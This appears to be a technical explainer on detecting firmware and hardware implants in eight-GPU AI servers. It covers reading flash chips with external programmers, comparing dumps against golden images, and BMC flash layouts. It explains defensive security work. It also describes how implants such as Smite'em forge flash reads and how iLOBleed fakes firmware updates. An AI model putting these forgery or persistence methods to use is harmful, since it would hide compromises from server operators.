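# Detecting implants in AI servers by reading flash chips externally and inspecting circuit boards

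## Why not simply ask a server what firmware it is running?

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that starts and controls its hardware. Every server runs firmware before the operating system loads, and several of its components keep running their own firmware for as long as they have power. An attacker who changes that code controls the machine from below the level where antivirus tools work, and keeps control even if the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls everything. Malicious code hidden in firmware is called a firmware implant. A hardware implant is a malicious part that an attacker adds to a circuit board or swaps for a genuine part.

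Operators usually find out what firmware a machine carries by querying the machine. The answer is a self-report, meaning any statement about a device's firmware that the device produces, from a version number to a complete copy made by its own software. Self-reports take almost no effort to get and are normally right on a clean machine, but on a machine with an implant, the malicious code may produce the answer. Some defenders therefore also read the chips with separate equipment and compare the boards with known-good ones.

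### The parts of an eight-GPU server

AI clusters are commonly built from servers with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* page describes a current server in which two Intel Xeon processors run the operating system, four switch chips link the GPUs to each other, and eight network adapters link the server to the rest of the cluster. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations describes the preceding B300 generation, in which the GPUs and their network adapters share one baseboard and the server also has a BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

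The server board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that lets operators control the server remotely even when its main processor is off. It can switch the server on and off, show its screen and replace its firmware. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny examined the BMC that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds into its servers and found that it has its own processor, memory, flash storage and network interface, all running as soon as the server is plugged in. It can also read and write over the server's internal buses, and the three researchers had used this access in earlier work to take over the main operating system.

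When a server powers on, its main processors have no program in memory, so they fetch their first instructions from SPI flash, a small memory chip that holds firmware and is read over a simple serial connection called SPI. This firmware is still called the BIOS. The BMC starts from its own flash, and many other parts carry firmware too. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists version numbers for 21 kinds of component, including GPUs, network adapters, power supplies, solid-state drives and several small programmable logic chips. Some of these store their firmware internally and have no separate flash chip whose pins an inspector could reach.

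### Four kinds of implant

An attacker can change the code, the chip that holds it, the board around it or the silicon itself.

| Implant | What the attacker does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altered flash contents | Rewrites the code on a genuine flash chip | Manufacture, shipping, service, or over a network once the server is running |
| Replaced flash chip | Swaps the chip for a similar-looking one, which may contain extra circuitry as well as different code | Board assembly, shipping, service |
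| Added part | Attaches a component that the design does not include, such as an interposer on the connection between two chips | Board assembly, shipping, service |
| Altered circuitry inside a chip | Changes the silicon of a part that has the right markings and sits in the right place | Chip design or fabrication; the chip then reaches the board at assembly or as a spare |

Altered flash contents are a firmware implant, and everything else in the table is a hardware implant. The distinction matters because soldering a part onto a board requires physical access, while rewriting flash often doesn't. An attacker who has broken into the operating system or the BMC can sometimes rewrite flash remotely, and can do it to many servers at once.

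Attackers may not find it very hard to get this access. In *Firmware Biopsy*, a 2016 talk, a Google engineer who signs as tweek listed remote deployment and hardware interception among the things that were still easy for attackers. In *Lights Out*, a talk on BMC security, Moore (2026) names counterfeit parts and second-hand riser cards (small boards that hold expansion cards) as a way onto a server's internal management bus. A repair that uses such parts can therefore compromise a server even if the buyer was careful at delivery.

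### How an implant forges a self-report

The simplest forgery is a false version number. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* manual shows that operators ordinarily check versions by sending one command over the network to the BMC, which returns a list. An attacker who has altered the BMC's firmware can put any text in that list. A problem elsewhere in the server can also corrupt the list, because the BMC relies on other components for information about themselves. According to Moore, nothing on that management bus verifies a component's identity.

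An attacker can forge even a complete copy of the firmware, although this means supplying millions of bytes that match the genuine version. *Copernicus 2* (Kovah, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated this. The four researchers worked at MITRE, an American non-profit, and had already released Copernicus, a free program that copies a computer's BIOS from its flash chip. They knew that malware could stop the program or alter the copy on its way to the disk. They then built a working attack, Smite'em, that alters the bytes before the program receives them.

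Smite'em lives in system management mode, a state of the processor that the BIOS sets up at startup and that ranks above the operating system. A special interrupt puts the processor into this mode and suspends everything else. On the Intel chipsets that the team studied, the forgery runs as follows:

1. The altered BIOS installs Smite'em and sets one bit in the flash controller, the circuit through which software reads the flash chip. From then on, the controller raises the special interrupt each time a read finishes.
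2. The reading program gives the controller an address, requests up to 64 bytes and starts the read.
3. The controller fetches the bytes and places them in its data registers. At this instant the registers hold the true contents of the chip, implant included.
4. The interrupt fires, and the processor suspends the reading program and runs Smite'em. If the address falls in a range that would expose the implant, Smite'em overwrites the registers with the bytes of the original, clean BIOS.
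5. The processor resumes the reading program, which collects the clean bytes and saves them.

Copying a 16-megabyte chip this way takes 262,144 reads, and Smite'em can intervene in each one. The program ends up with a perfect copy of some other firmware instead of what is on the chip. No flash-reading software at the time accounted for the interrupt bit, and the team listed several well-known tools, including its own, that Smite'em could fool.

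The reading program could clear the bit first, but Kovah and colleagues described several ways an attacker could respond. Malicious code in the operating system could keep setting the bit again. A hidden layer of software beneath the operating system could report the bit as clear when it was set. The attacker could also tamper with the reading program, and has more reason to do so as the program improves. Kovah and colleagues also described another version of Smite'em that doesn't need the bit. A helper, ideally on a separate card, watches the flash controller and triggers the interrupt itself when it detects a read.

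The MITRE team's own answer was Copernicus 2, which used Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, a processor feature that can start a small program in a known state with the special interrupts switched off. The program computed a cryptographic fingerprint of the flash contents and passed it to a security chip, which signed it. The operator was then supposed to check the signature on another machine. (This is related to what the industry now calls attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the firmware or software a machine has loaded.) According to the slides, computers without the Intel feature stayed exposed. The method also relied on a module of Intel code in which other researchers had already found a serious bug, and Intel's licence did not allow the team to examine it for more.

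Suppressing those interrupts stopped Smite'em, but seven months later the abstract of the same group's *SENTER Sandman* (Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2014) explained that the ability to suppress them also helps an attacker break into certain BIOSes, and that the group had revised Copernicus 2 to avoid enabling this. MITRE was licensing the tool to companies, so its claim that nobody should trust a BIOS measurement made without the Intel feature was partly a sales pitch. The demonstration does not depend on that claim, because it follows from how the flash controller worked.

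The chipsets are old now, but the weakness isn't limited to them. tweek drew the system as a stack with hardware at the bottom, then firmware, then the operating system, then programs, and pointed out that a software tool runs near the top but measures something near the bottom. Every layer in between can change the result. The talk suggested reading each piece of firmware in at least two ways, so that an attacker has to falsify all the readings consistently. This makes hiding harder, but not impossible.

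Self-reports still have some value. Kovah and colleagues recommended their first tool, whose results could be forged, for machines that could not run the second. They reasoned that many attackers would not have expected anyone to check.

### iLOBleed, an implant that faked its own removal

Smite'em was a laboratory demonstration, but in December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, described an implant that attackers had used on real servers. The implant, which Amnpardaz named iLOBleed, sat in the firmware of iLO, HPE's BMC. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, which quotes the firm's report, says that Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020. The implant survived reinstallation of the operating system and kept erasing the servers' disks at intervals in case the owner had restored them.

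The implant also blocked firmware updates, which most administrators would have used to remove it. It simulated the installation's progress and then displayed the new version number. The deception was visible on the iLO login page, because HPE had changed the page's design between releases. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security tools, reproduces a screenshot from Amnpardaz in which an infected controller displays version 2.55 on the page layout of version 2.30. An administrator who checked only the version number would have recorded a successful update.

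HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about how much an update would help. In a notice reproduced by BugZero (2022), HPE said that the problem affected only the fourth generation, iLO 4, and came from a flaw it had patched in 2017. It told customers to install that patch. In a thread on HPE's customer forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a contributor from Amnpardaz replied that customers who installed it could still be at risk, because an implant already on the controller would fake the installation. An attacker could also infect a patched controller by putting back an older, vulnerable version of the firmware, and then restore the newer version.

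Périgaud and colleagues, who had discovered the 2017 flaw, independently supported the second point. They found that iLO 4 set no minimum version for updates, so it accepted old versions. They also found that at startup each stage of the firmware verified the signature on the next, but nothing verified the first stage. An attacker who could rewrite the first stage could therefore disable the later checks. HPE's advice was sound for closing the known way in, but it gave owners no way to tell whether the patch had really been written to the chip, and the version number was useless for checking this.

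iLOBleed is well known, but nearly all the evidence on it comes from one firm, Amnpardaz. The firm did not name the attackers, and nobody has established how they first got in. HPE did not dispute the discovery itself. In mid-January 2022, the Amnpardaz contributor wrote that there was no trusted way to verify a server's firmware directly. Two weeks later, the forum reported that the firm had released an open-source scanner to do this.

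Later findings suggest that BMCs are not much safer. The next generation, iLO 5, added a check built into the chip's hardware, but Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny had already found a critical flaw in its startup process and used it to load a rogue software image (*HPE iLO 5 security*, 2021). In June 2025, a flaw in AMI MegaRAC, a widely used brand of BMC firmware, became the first BMC flaw on the American government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Moore used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws in BMCs and similar remote-management devices. Most of them require a valid login, and Moore rated 23 as high or critical. These findings don't show how many servers carry implants, but they do mean that attackers have had plenty of chances to place one where the version number would not reveal it.

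### Looking from outside

External inspection does not rely on code running on the suspect server. To read a flash chip, an inspector connects a separate tool, called an external programmer, to the chip's pins, copies the chip's entire contents, and compares this copy, or dump, with a golden image, a firmware copy trusted to be genuine. Optical comparison checks photographs of a board against a trusted reference, the golden board, for parts that are extra, missing or different. A component audit checks each part against the bill of materials, the list of everything that should be on the board. X-ray imaging shows what lies under chips and between the layers of a board, and one form of it, computed tomography (CT), combines many views into a three-dimensional picture. Electrical measurements test whether the circuits' behavior has changed.

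All of this takes time at each machine, which is the trade-off that tweek described. Physical reading gives more trustworthy results, but software reaches more computers. How much that matters depends on the size of the fleet. A cluster of 10,000 eight-GPU servers, for example, would contain 80,000 GPUs, as many as about 156 of the 64-server clusters that NVIDIA sells as a unit. At 24 kilowatts a server, it would draw about 240 megawatts before cooling. If each server resembled the DGX B300, which has 21 kinds of component that carry firmware, then counting the eight GPUs, eight network adapters and two internal switches individually gives at least 36 places per server where firmware resides, or 360,000 across the cluster.

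## How is a flash chip read from outside the server?

A flash chip returns its contents to any device that sends the right signals to its pins. Normally the server's own circuitry sends them, but an inspector can use an external programmer instead, typically a USB device that costs between $5 and $90, plugged into a laptop that has never been part of the cluster. If the server is off, none of its code runs, so an implant like Smite'em can't alter the bytes as the programmer copies them.

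### The wires and the read command

Small flash chips usually have eight pins. Two supply power and ground. Four carry signals: chip select, which activates only this chip among those sharing the same wires; a clock, which sets the speed of the transfer; a data line into the chip; and a data line out of it. The remaining two, write-protect and hold, have to stay at a high voltage during a read. On a finished board, resistors usually keep them there, according to Libreboot's *Read/write 25XX NOR flash via SPI protocol*, a guide from a project that distributes open-source BIOS replacements.

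To read the chip, the programmer activates chip select and sends a one-byte command, 03 in hexadecimal, followed by a three-byte address. The chip then outputs the byte stored at that address, one bit per clock tick, and continues with the bytes that follow for as long as the clock runs. The programmer can read the whole chip by starting at address zero and keeping the clock running. Three address bytes cover only 16 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), so larger chips need a variant of the command with a four-byte address.

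Two open-source programs, flashrom and its offshoot flashprog, handle these details for most chips and programmers. They produce a file exactly as large as the chip's capacity, containing code, settings and blank space in the order the chip stores them. flashrom warns that some chips have small one-time-programmable areas that it can't read.

An external read can also reach data that software on the server can't. A log on the bug tracker of coreboot, another open-source firmware project, shows flashrom running on an Intel server board where the chipset blocked access to about 48 MiB of the single 64 MiB flash chip. The blocked region belongs to Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller inside the chipset. The chipset can block only requests that pass through it, so a programmer connected to the flash chip's pins can still read the region.

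### One read-out in order

1. Disconnect all power. Shutting the server down is not enough, because standby power keeps the BMC running. For a full power cycle of the DGX B300, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* tells operators to unplug every power supply or cut the power upstream, and a sample inventory of that server lists twelve supplies. The inspector also removes any coin-cell battery and waits about 30 seconds for the capacitors to drain.
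2. Find the chip, photograph it and note the part number on its surface. A dot or notch marks pin 1. Some boards split one firmware image across two chips, and the inspector then has to read both.
3. Look up the chip's voltage in its data sheet and set the programmer to match. Most chips need either 3.3 or 1.8 volts.
4. Attach the programmer while it is still off. Some boards have a header for this purpose, often with the label "ISP" or "SPI". Otherwise, a spring-loaded clip that grips the chip's legs costs $20 to $50, according to flashrom's *In-System Programming*. Switch the programmer on only when the clip is in place, since a live clip can short two pins together.
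5. Read the chip's identity code, a short number that gives its maker and model. flashrom and flashprog do this automatically and use the code to look up the chip's size. A missing or meaningless code usually indicates a bad contact. A valid code that contradicts the part number on the surface needs investigating, because somebody may have replaced or relabelled the chip.
6. Copy the whole chip to a file. Then take the clip off, put it back on and make a second copy.
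7. Compare the two files. If they differ, fix the connection and start again. Reattaching the clip matters because a contact that is bad in the same way both times can produce the same wrong file twice.
8. Compute a hash of the dump, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and record it with the server's serial number, the chip's position, part number and identity code, the time, and everyone who handled the board. Without this record, nobody can later show which server the dump came from or that the chip stayed in place between the rack and the workbench.

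Libreboot's example uses SHA-1 for the comparison, which is good enough to catch errors from a loose wire. SHA-256 is better for the permanent record, because researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash. In flashrom, -r reads the chip and -w erases and rewrites it, so careful typing matters.

### When the rest of the board interferes

Many reads fail because the chip shares its wires with other parts on the board. The programmer has to power the chip, but the chip's supply pin often connects to a line that feeds much of the board. One user's Raspberry Pi, a small computer that can serve as a programmer, would not start with the flash chip attached. Stuge (2016), in *your preferred method for supplying power to chip for RPi spi flashing*, explained that the rest of the motherboard was drawing too much current, not the flash chip. A PC motherboard has 10 to 20 supply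 voltages that have to come on in a strict order, and powering just one can leave other chips in an undefined state.

Some of those chips may start up far enough to use the flash themselves. According to Libreboot, if the programmer and the chipset then drive the same line to opposite voltages, the stronger output sets the voltage and the data becomes unreliable. Hobach (2017), in *Getting inconsistent reads with a Raspberry Pi*, reported this kind of trouble with two flash chips in a laptop. The workaround Hobach posted was to run the laptop from its own power adapter and measure the voltage on the chip-select pin before reading the flash. A steady 3.3 volts indicated that no other part was using the flash.

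The cleanest remedy is a diode, a component that lets current flow in only one direction, on the chip's supply line. Some boards already have one, and coreboot's *Flashing firmware externally supplying direct power* describes powering the chip from the programmer as safe on those boards. On others, somebody has to add the diode, as coreboot's instructions for the Supermicro X11SSM-F server board once called for. Where there is no diode, coreboot's *Flashing firmware externally supplying no power* recommends leaving the programmer's power wire disconnected and letting the board power the chip, with the machine in a sleep or soft-off state. Holding the board in reset sometimes works too, but some Intel chipsets react only to the start of the reset signal, and their Management Engine then continues to use the flash. For these chipsets, flashrom suggests triggering the reset repeatedly at short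 intervals.

These guides are for people installing firmware on machines they trust. Letting the board power the chip is riskier when an inspector is looking for an implant, because standby power also runs the BMC. If the BMC can reach the same flash, malicious code on it could interfere with the read. For the BIOS and BMC chips in particular, an inspector should use a diode or remove the chip from the board before resorting to standby power.

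Poor wiring causes a different kind of error, in which individual bits flip. Erased flash is all ones, so each blank byte should read as FF in hexadecimal. In a coreboot (2022) mailing-list exchange, a user's blank bytes read as FB or F7, each with one bit wrong, and the person who replied blamed a flaky connection. Libreboot recommends signal wires of equal length, no longer than 10 centimetres. flashrom's *Common problems* allows up to 20 centimetres, and suggests small resistors in the signal lines and a capacitor across the chip's power pins. A slower clock often helps too. Making two copies also helps distinguish these errors from altered firmware, because the errors tend to move between reads while the alterations stay in place.

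According to Libreboot, a typical 3.3-volt flash chip tolerates 2.7 to 3.6 volts, and a higher voltage can destroy it, though a lower one does no harm. Libreboot also warns against using the CH341A, a cheap and very popular programmer, with a clip, because unmodified versions can put 5 volts on the data lines. It says damage is unlikely in practice, and newer versions have a voltage switch, but an inspector working on expensive servers has little reason to take the risk.

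### Chips that no clip fits

A clip needs legs to grip, and not all flash chips have them. The WSON8 package has flat metal pads along its underside. Clips slip off it, but there are spring-loaded probes that press against the pads. In a ball grid array, the contacts are solder balls under the chip, where neither a clip nor a probe can reach. The inspector has to remove such a chip to read it, unless the board has a header or test points on the same lines. coreboot's *Flashing firmware standalone* also recommends removal when every method of reading in place has failed.

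Libreboot's procedure for removing a WSON8 chip is to cover the surrounding area with heat-resistant tape and aluminium foil, apply flux, and blow air at 330 to 340 °C over the chip. The solder melts within about a minute, and the inspector lifts the chip off with tweezers. The inspector then reads it in a socket, away from the board, which avoids the interference problems.

The main danger in removing the chip is damage to the board. Heat can loosen the joints of neighboring parts, and pulling before the solder has melted can tear off the copper pads underneath. Such faults may not show up until the server is back in service. Alternatives to full removal aren't obviously safer. In the flashrom mailing-list thread *In situ Thinkpad E420 Sandy Bridge/Cougar Point PCH*, a contributor mentions cutting only the chip's supply pin and soldering it back together afterwards, but advises against it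 because of the risk to the pad.

coreboot recommends soldering a socket in place of the chip, which makes every later read quick and safe. The drawback for a data center is that a socket also makes it quick to swap the chip, so an operator who fits one should probably add a tamper-evident seal.

### How long a read takes

A 64 MiB chip holds 536,870,912 bits. One data line at 20 MHz carries 20 million bits a second, so reading the whole chip takes about 27 seconds. That clock rate is realistic, because the Intel server board in coreboot's log was configured to read its own flash at 17 MHz, or at 30 MHz with a faster version of the read command.

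Real programmers vary a lot in speed. The clock rates below come from Debian's *FLASHPROG(8)* (2026), the flashprog manual, except for the Raspberry Pi Pico, which Libreboot says is limited by its 12-megabit USB connection. The last column multiplies users' published timings for 16 MiB chips by four.

| Programmer | Limit | 64 MiB in theory | 64 MiB at measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH341A | 2 MHz | 4 min 28 s | 16 min |
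| Raspberry Pi Pico | 12 Mbit/s | 45 s | 2 min |
| Tigard | 30 MHz | 18 s | 2 min 48 s |
| CH347F | 60 MHz | 9 s | 16 s |

Measured read times are about two to nine times the theoretical ones, partly because some users ran their programmers below the maximum clock rate and partly, no doubt, because of delays in the USB link and the software. Some programmers can also use several data lines at once. The FT4222H uses up to four, but even at its full bandwidth of 52.8 megabits a second, reading 64 MiB would take about 10 seconds. With a good programmer, two full copies therefore take well under a minute.

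A developer of fwupd, a Linux program for updating firmware, wrote on a GNOME blog that getting a BIOS image takes a $2 programmer and 30 seconds with a clip. This is plausible if the machine is already open and the chip is easy to reach. The estimate excludes the time needed to take a server out of service, unplug its power supplies, pull out its trays, find the chips, check their voltages, and put everything back. In a data center, these steps take much longer than copying the data, and a faster programmer would not shorten them.

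### Which chips in an AI server?

NVIDIA publishes lists of the firmware in its servers, but these count firmware entries, and the number of flash chips has to be estimated from them. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* gives a sample inventory for the DGX B300. These are the devices in it that probably keep their firmware in external flash:

| Part of the server | Devices | Count |
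|---|---|---|
| Motherboard tray | BIOS, BMC, two PCIe switches, two network cards | 6 |
| GPU tray | Eight GPUs, eight ConnectX-8 network adapters, two NVLink switches, one network adapter that manages them, one programmable logic chip (FPGA), one management controller | 21 |

PCIe switches connect the processors to other devices, NVLink switches connect the GPUs to each other, and the management controller acts as a second BMC for only the GPU tray. With one flash chip per device, each server has 27 chips, and the cluster of 10,000 servers has 270,000.

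The true number could be higher. The inventory also lists seven root-of-trust chips, which check another component's firmware before it starts, and twelve System Management Agents, small chips that help manage the others. If each of these had its own external flash chip, the total would be 46. Some devices may also have a backup flash chip, and a single network card may need several. The BlueField-3, listed in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, may be one such card, because its predecessor, the BlueField-2, has its own BMC and root-of-trust chip. The number could also be lower, because some of the 27 devices might share a flash chip. The count excludes power supplies, drives and the smaller logic chips because they generally store firmware internally.

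An inspector also has to redo the count for each model. NVIDIA's sample inventory for the earlier DGX B200 lists 17 root-of-trust chips, including one for each GPU, while the B300 inventory lists none for the GPUs.

The BIOS and BMC chips are the obvious ones to read first, since they control the rest of the server and are probably the easiest to reach. The B300's list includes a DC-SCM, a plug-in card that usually holds the BMC and its flash, so an inspector may be able to remove the card and read the flash on a bench. The chips in the GPU tray are harder to reach because large heat sinks cover the GPU modules. An inspector may have to remove the heat sinks to get to the chips underneath, then refit them properly.

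By a rough estimate, reading the chips takes much less time than handling them. NVIDIA's manual for its NVLink switch trays lists update files of about 65 MB for the BMC, 17 MB for the BIOS and 11 MB for the FPGA. If a B300 has three 64 MiB chips, for the BIOS and the two management controllers, and 24 chips of 16 MiB, they hold 576 MiB in total. Reading that at 20 MHz would take about four minutes, or eight minutes for two copies. If finding, checking and clipping onto each chip took five minutes, handling all 27 would add two and a quarter hours.

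### Reading through another chip on the board

On some boards, a second chip can read the flash, so the inspector doesn't have to attach anything to the flash chip's pins. Chromebooks, for example, have a Google security chip with its own connection to the flash chips of the main processor and the embedded controller, which runs the keyboard and battery. According to flashrom's *Manual page*, flashrom can read either flash chip this way from another computer over a USB debugging connection. The main processor's firmware takes no part in the transfer, so the inspector has to trust the security chip rather than that firmware.

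NVIDIA's server boards have something similar, the System Management Agent, which can read and write the flash of other components. Chen (2025), in *New NV_SMA_SPI programmer*, proposed adding support for it to flashrom, which has since adopted the proposal. Chen tested three models of flash chip, and Kai, writing from an NVIDIA address, posted a log of a successful test with a fourth, a 128 MiB chip. Going by their part numbers, two of the four run at 1.8 volts and two at about 3 volts, so anyone using a clip on such boards can't assume that one voltage setting fits every chip.

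Reading 128 MiB takes about nine and a half minutes at 1.875 MHz, the default clock used in Kai's test, and would take 72 seconds at 15 MHz, the example setting in the flashrom manual. Even the slower speed is manageable, because thousands of servers could run the read at the same time without anyone opening them.

If the BMC runs flashrom, an implant in it could replace the bytes after the agent returns them, much as Smite'em did. A BMC that reads its own flash this way is still reporting on itself. Chen expected BMCs to be the main users of the feature, and the log shows flashrom running on a small ARM processor of the kind that BMCs use. An attacker could also alter the agent's own firmware.

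The method is more useful for other components, once the inspector has checked the BMC and the agent another way. The inspector could read the BMC's flash with a clip, confirm it is clean, and then use that BMC to collect dumps from the GPUs and network adapters, if the agents connect to their flash. Clip reads of a few of those chips would show whether the two methods agree. This is close to tweek's advice about multiple readings, and it would need far fewer than 27 clip reads per server.

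## What is the dump compared with, and why do clean machines differ?

An inspector can learn little from a dump without comparing it with a golden image. The simplest comparison is to hash both files and see whether the hashes match. On most server chips, the hashes differ even when the server is clean, because each server writes different bytes to its flash as it runs.

Eclypsium's *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems*, a study of Supermicro servers, describes BMC chips with a section for settings and event logs. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, stores network addresses, user accounts and the keys that identify each machine in remote logins. BIOS chips also vary between machines. Modern BIOSes follow a standard called UEFI, and *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes one with fixed code and a variables section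 that holds certificates, lists of allowed and blocked software, and user settings. tweek expected every BIOS dump to be different for this reason.

The vendor's update file can also differ from the contents of a clean chip. Eclypsium bought a Supermicro X11 board and read its BMC chip with an external programmer before installing a processor. In the update file, Supermicro had encrypted the first 96 or 192 bytes of several regions, but the chip held those bytes unencrypted. An inspector who compared the two byte by byte would have raised an alarm on every clean X11 board.

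### A 64 MiB dump, region by region

The inspector therefore splits the dump into regions, hashes the fixed code, reads the variable data as files and settings, and checks whatever lies between. The table shows this for a 64 MiB BMC chip running OpenBMC, with the layout from Bytedance's *openbmc-flash-layout-64.dtsi* (2020). It applies when the dump and the golden image are the same firmware version.

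| Region | Size | Contents | Expected differences | Differences for an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u-boot | 896 KiB | First program the BMC loads from flash | None | Any |
| u-boot-env | 128 KiB | Startup settings | Network address | Startup commands, options passed to the operating system |
| kernel | 9 MiB | Core of the operating system | None | Any |
| rofs | 32 MiB | Read-only files, including the BMC's programs | None | Any |
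| rwfs | 22 MiB | Writable files | Addresses, known accounts, login keys, logs | Programs, scripts, unknown accounts, any file that replaces one in rofs |

About 65% of this chip should match the golden image exactly. The rest needs closer inspection because, by default, OpenBMC lays the writable filesystem (rwfs) over the entire read-only one (rofs), so a file in rwfs is used instead of any file at the same path in rofs. An attacker could put an altered login program in rwfs, and the BMC would run it even though the hash of rofs was still correct. The inspector therefore has to unpack rwfs and account for every file in it. OpenBMC also supports a layout that overlays only two directories, which leaves fewer places to hide a replacement.

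The startup settings can also change what the BMC runs. *[PATCH openbmc 0/6] Persistent 1*, a set of changes to OpenBMC, mentions using them to configure the network address, boot over the network and pass options to the operating system. Miller (2020), in *How to let openbmc's kernel load jffs2 file system*, describes a setting that makes the BMC assemble its writable files in memory instead of in flash. Network addresses normally differ between machines, but an unexplained startup option is abnormal.

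Bytedance's regions fill the whole chip, but other layouts leave gaps. NVIDIA's GB200 servers, according to the Linux kernel's *aspeed-bmc-nvidia-gb200nvl-bmc.dts*, have one BMC flash chip for code and another for settings and logs. Huang (2026), in *[PATCH v4 2/2] ARM*, submitted the same arrangement for the newer Vera Rubin platform. The split helps the inspector because nearly all of the code chip should be identical on every server. However, the code chip has an unassigned 128 KiB gap exactly where Bytedance's layout keeps the startup settings, and NVIDIA reserves the code chip's last 4 KiB for a root-of-trust chip. The GB200's settings chip also has 7.75 MiB unassigned after its last region. If the DGX B300 also uses two chips per BMC, the earlier estimate of 27 flash chips per server is too low.

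An attacker could keep code or stolen data in such a gap. Something outside the gap would have to load the code, and if all the fixed regions match, the variable data is the first place to look for that trigger. Checking a gap is usually quick because it should contain only blank FF bytes. Other bytes may be harmless if an update erased only the space it needed and left behind the end of an older, longer version.

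A BIOS allows a finer comparison, because its code consists of hundreds of separate programs. CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that began at Intel, can list the programs in a clean image and then check a dump against that list. Firmware Security's *chipsec gets new uefi whitelist command* (2017) collects posts in which a CHIPSEC developer demonstrated the method on an implant called DarkMatter. The infected image contained 279 programs and the clean one 276. DarkMatter could also modify existing programs, which a count would miss, so the inspector has to compare each program's hash. The analyst then has a few programs to examine instead of a whole chip.

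The inspector should keep the golden hashes away from the server. The 2026 UEFI prototype stored the expected hash in the variables section of the flash, where an attacker could have replaced it, so the designers had to add a signature to prevent this.

### Where a golden image comes from

Most operators would start with the vendor's published release. It gives an exact reference for each version if the vendor publishes every version it ships and the inspector can convert the update file into the form stored on the chip. It doesn't show that the release itself is clean, and outsiders can rarely check. According to *TPMSpy* (2026), a study of how computers measure their own startup, hardware vendors typically use closed firmware and don't document what it should record. The study could compare measurements between versions but could not predict what they should be.

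Building the firmware from source removes the need to trust the vendor's build machines, but it requires the complete source code and a build process that produces identical bytes every time. Few servers have had complete firmware source code available. MIT CSAIL's *Bringing Linux back to the BIOS with LinuxBoot*, an announcement of a talk about an open alternative, criticized the dependence of server security on proprietary firmware that outsiders could not review. Source code can also be malicious. In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, and anyone who built the affected release would have reproduced the backdoor.

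Comparing with an earlier dump of the same machine produces the fewest false alarms, since the serial numbers and most of the settings stay the same. It works well for checking a server after a repair. But if an implant was already there when the operator took the first dump, the reference contains the implant too.

The last option is to compare many machines with each other. The inspector groups servers by model and firmware version and treats the most common hash of each region as genuine. This works especially well in a cluster of 10,000 similar servers and doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. The method fails if most of the group carries the same implant, either because somebody altered the whole batch before delivery or because an attacker on the management network rewrote the firmware on every BMC.

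| Golden image | One server altered after delivery | Whole batch altered before delivery | Vendor's release compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's release | Found | Found | Missed |
| Build from source | Found | Found | Found if the source is clean |
| Earlier dump of the same machine | Found | Missed | Missed, because the change looks like a normal update |
| Agreement among machines | Found | Missed | Missed |

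"Found" here means that the dump contains the altered bytes and the inspector has checked the region that holds them. Comparing the dump with both the vendor's release and dumps from other machines covers the first two cases fairly well. Servers bought from another seller at another time can help expose a bad batch, but if the vendor's release is itself compromised, they would carry it too. For most server firmware, the operator would then have no clean reference.

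### How Google compared its machines in 2016

By 2016, Google was trying to verify that a fleet of computers ran the vendors' original firmware. tweek's *Firmware Biopsy* talk described how the team built CHIPSEC into GRR, Google's open-source tool for investigating computers remotely, and used it to copy the contents of BIOS flash chips. This failed on some machines because their chipsets were too old, CHIPSEC did not support them, or they lacked disk space. An implant like Smite'em could have forged these copies because they were read through software, but a dump from an external programmer can be compared with the vendor's firmware in the same way.

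A separate server compared the images with official versions. tweek also listed three other possible references: earlier images from the same machine, images from other machines with the same BIOS version, and copies of the same firmware obtained by a different method. Hashing whole images produced too much noise, so the team used existing open-source programs to take the images apart. The analysts still had to write rules by hand for each vendor and BIOS version to suppress false alarms. tweek warned that the spaces between regions needed extra care and that some regions would remain unexamined.

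tweek reported finding insecure settings, not implants. Some chips had access rules that let the main processor read and write regions that should have been off limits to it. On other machines, the team could copy the Management Engine's firmware even though the access rules forbade it, while similar machines with the same BIOS version behaved normally. The likely cause was a chipset pin that overrides the flash protection, which some manufacturers connect to a jumper on the board and others to the embedded controller. Comparing similar machines exposed a weakness that a check against the vendor's BIOS file could easily have missed.

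tweek gave no false alarm rate, meaning the probability that an inspection flags a clean server, but even a low rate matters when implants are rare. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, makes this point about software vulnerabilities. Suppose 10 servers in the 10,000-server cluster carry implants, and the comparison flags all of them along with 1% of the clean ones. The analyst receives about 110 alarms, of which 100 are false.

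False alarms in firmware comparison are easier to handle because they tend to repeat. If a harmless difference comes from a particular BIOS version, it appears on every server with that version, so the analyst can investigate it once and write a rule to ignore it. The workload then depends on the number of distinct differences, not the number of servers. However, a rule that is too broad can hide real tampering. Ignoring all of rwfs, for instance, would eliminate most of the noise but also hide the altered login program.

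### Published hashes and private databases

Some vendors now publish reference values. By 2017, Apple had a tool that compared a Mac's firmware with measurements from Apple and could also check a separate firmware file (*EFICHECK(8)*, BSD System Manager's Manual, 2017). The current industry format is the reference integrity manifest, a list of the measurements that a given firmware version should produce, which the vendor normally signs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) sets out a standard for it.

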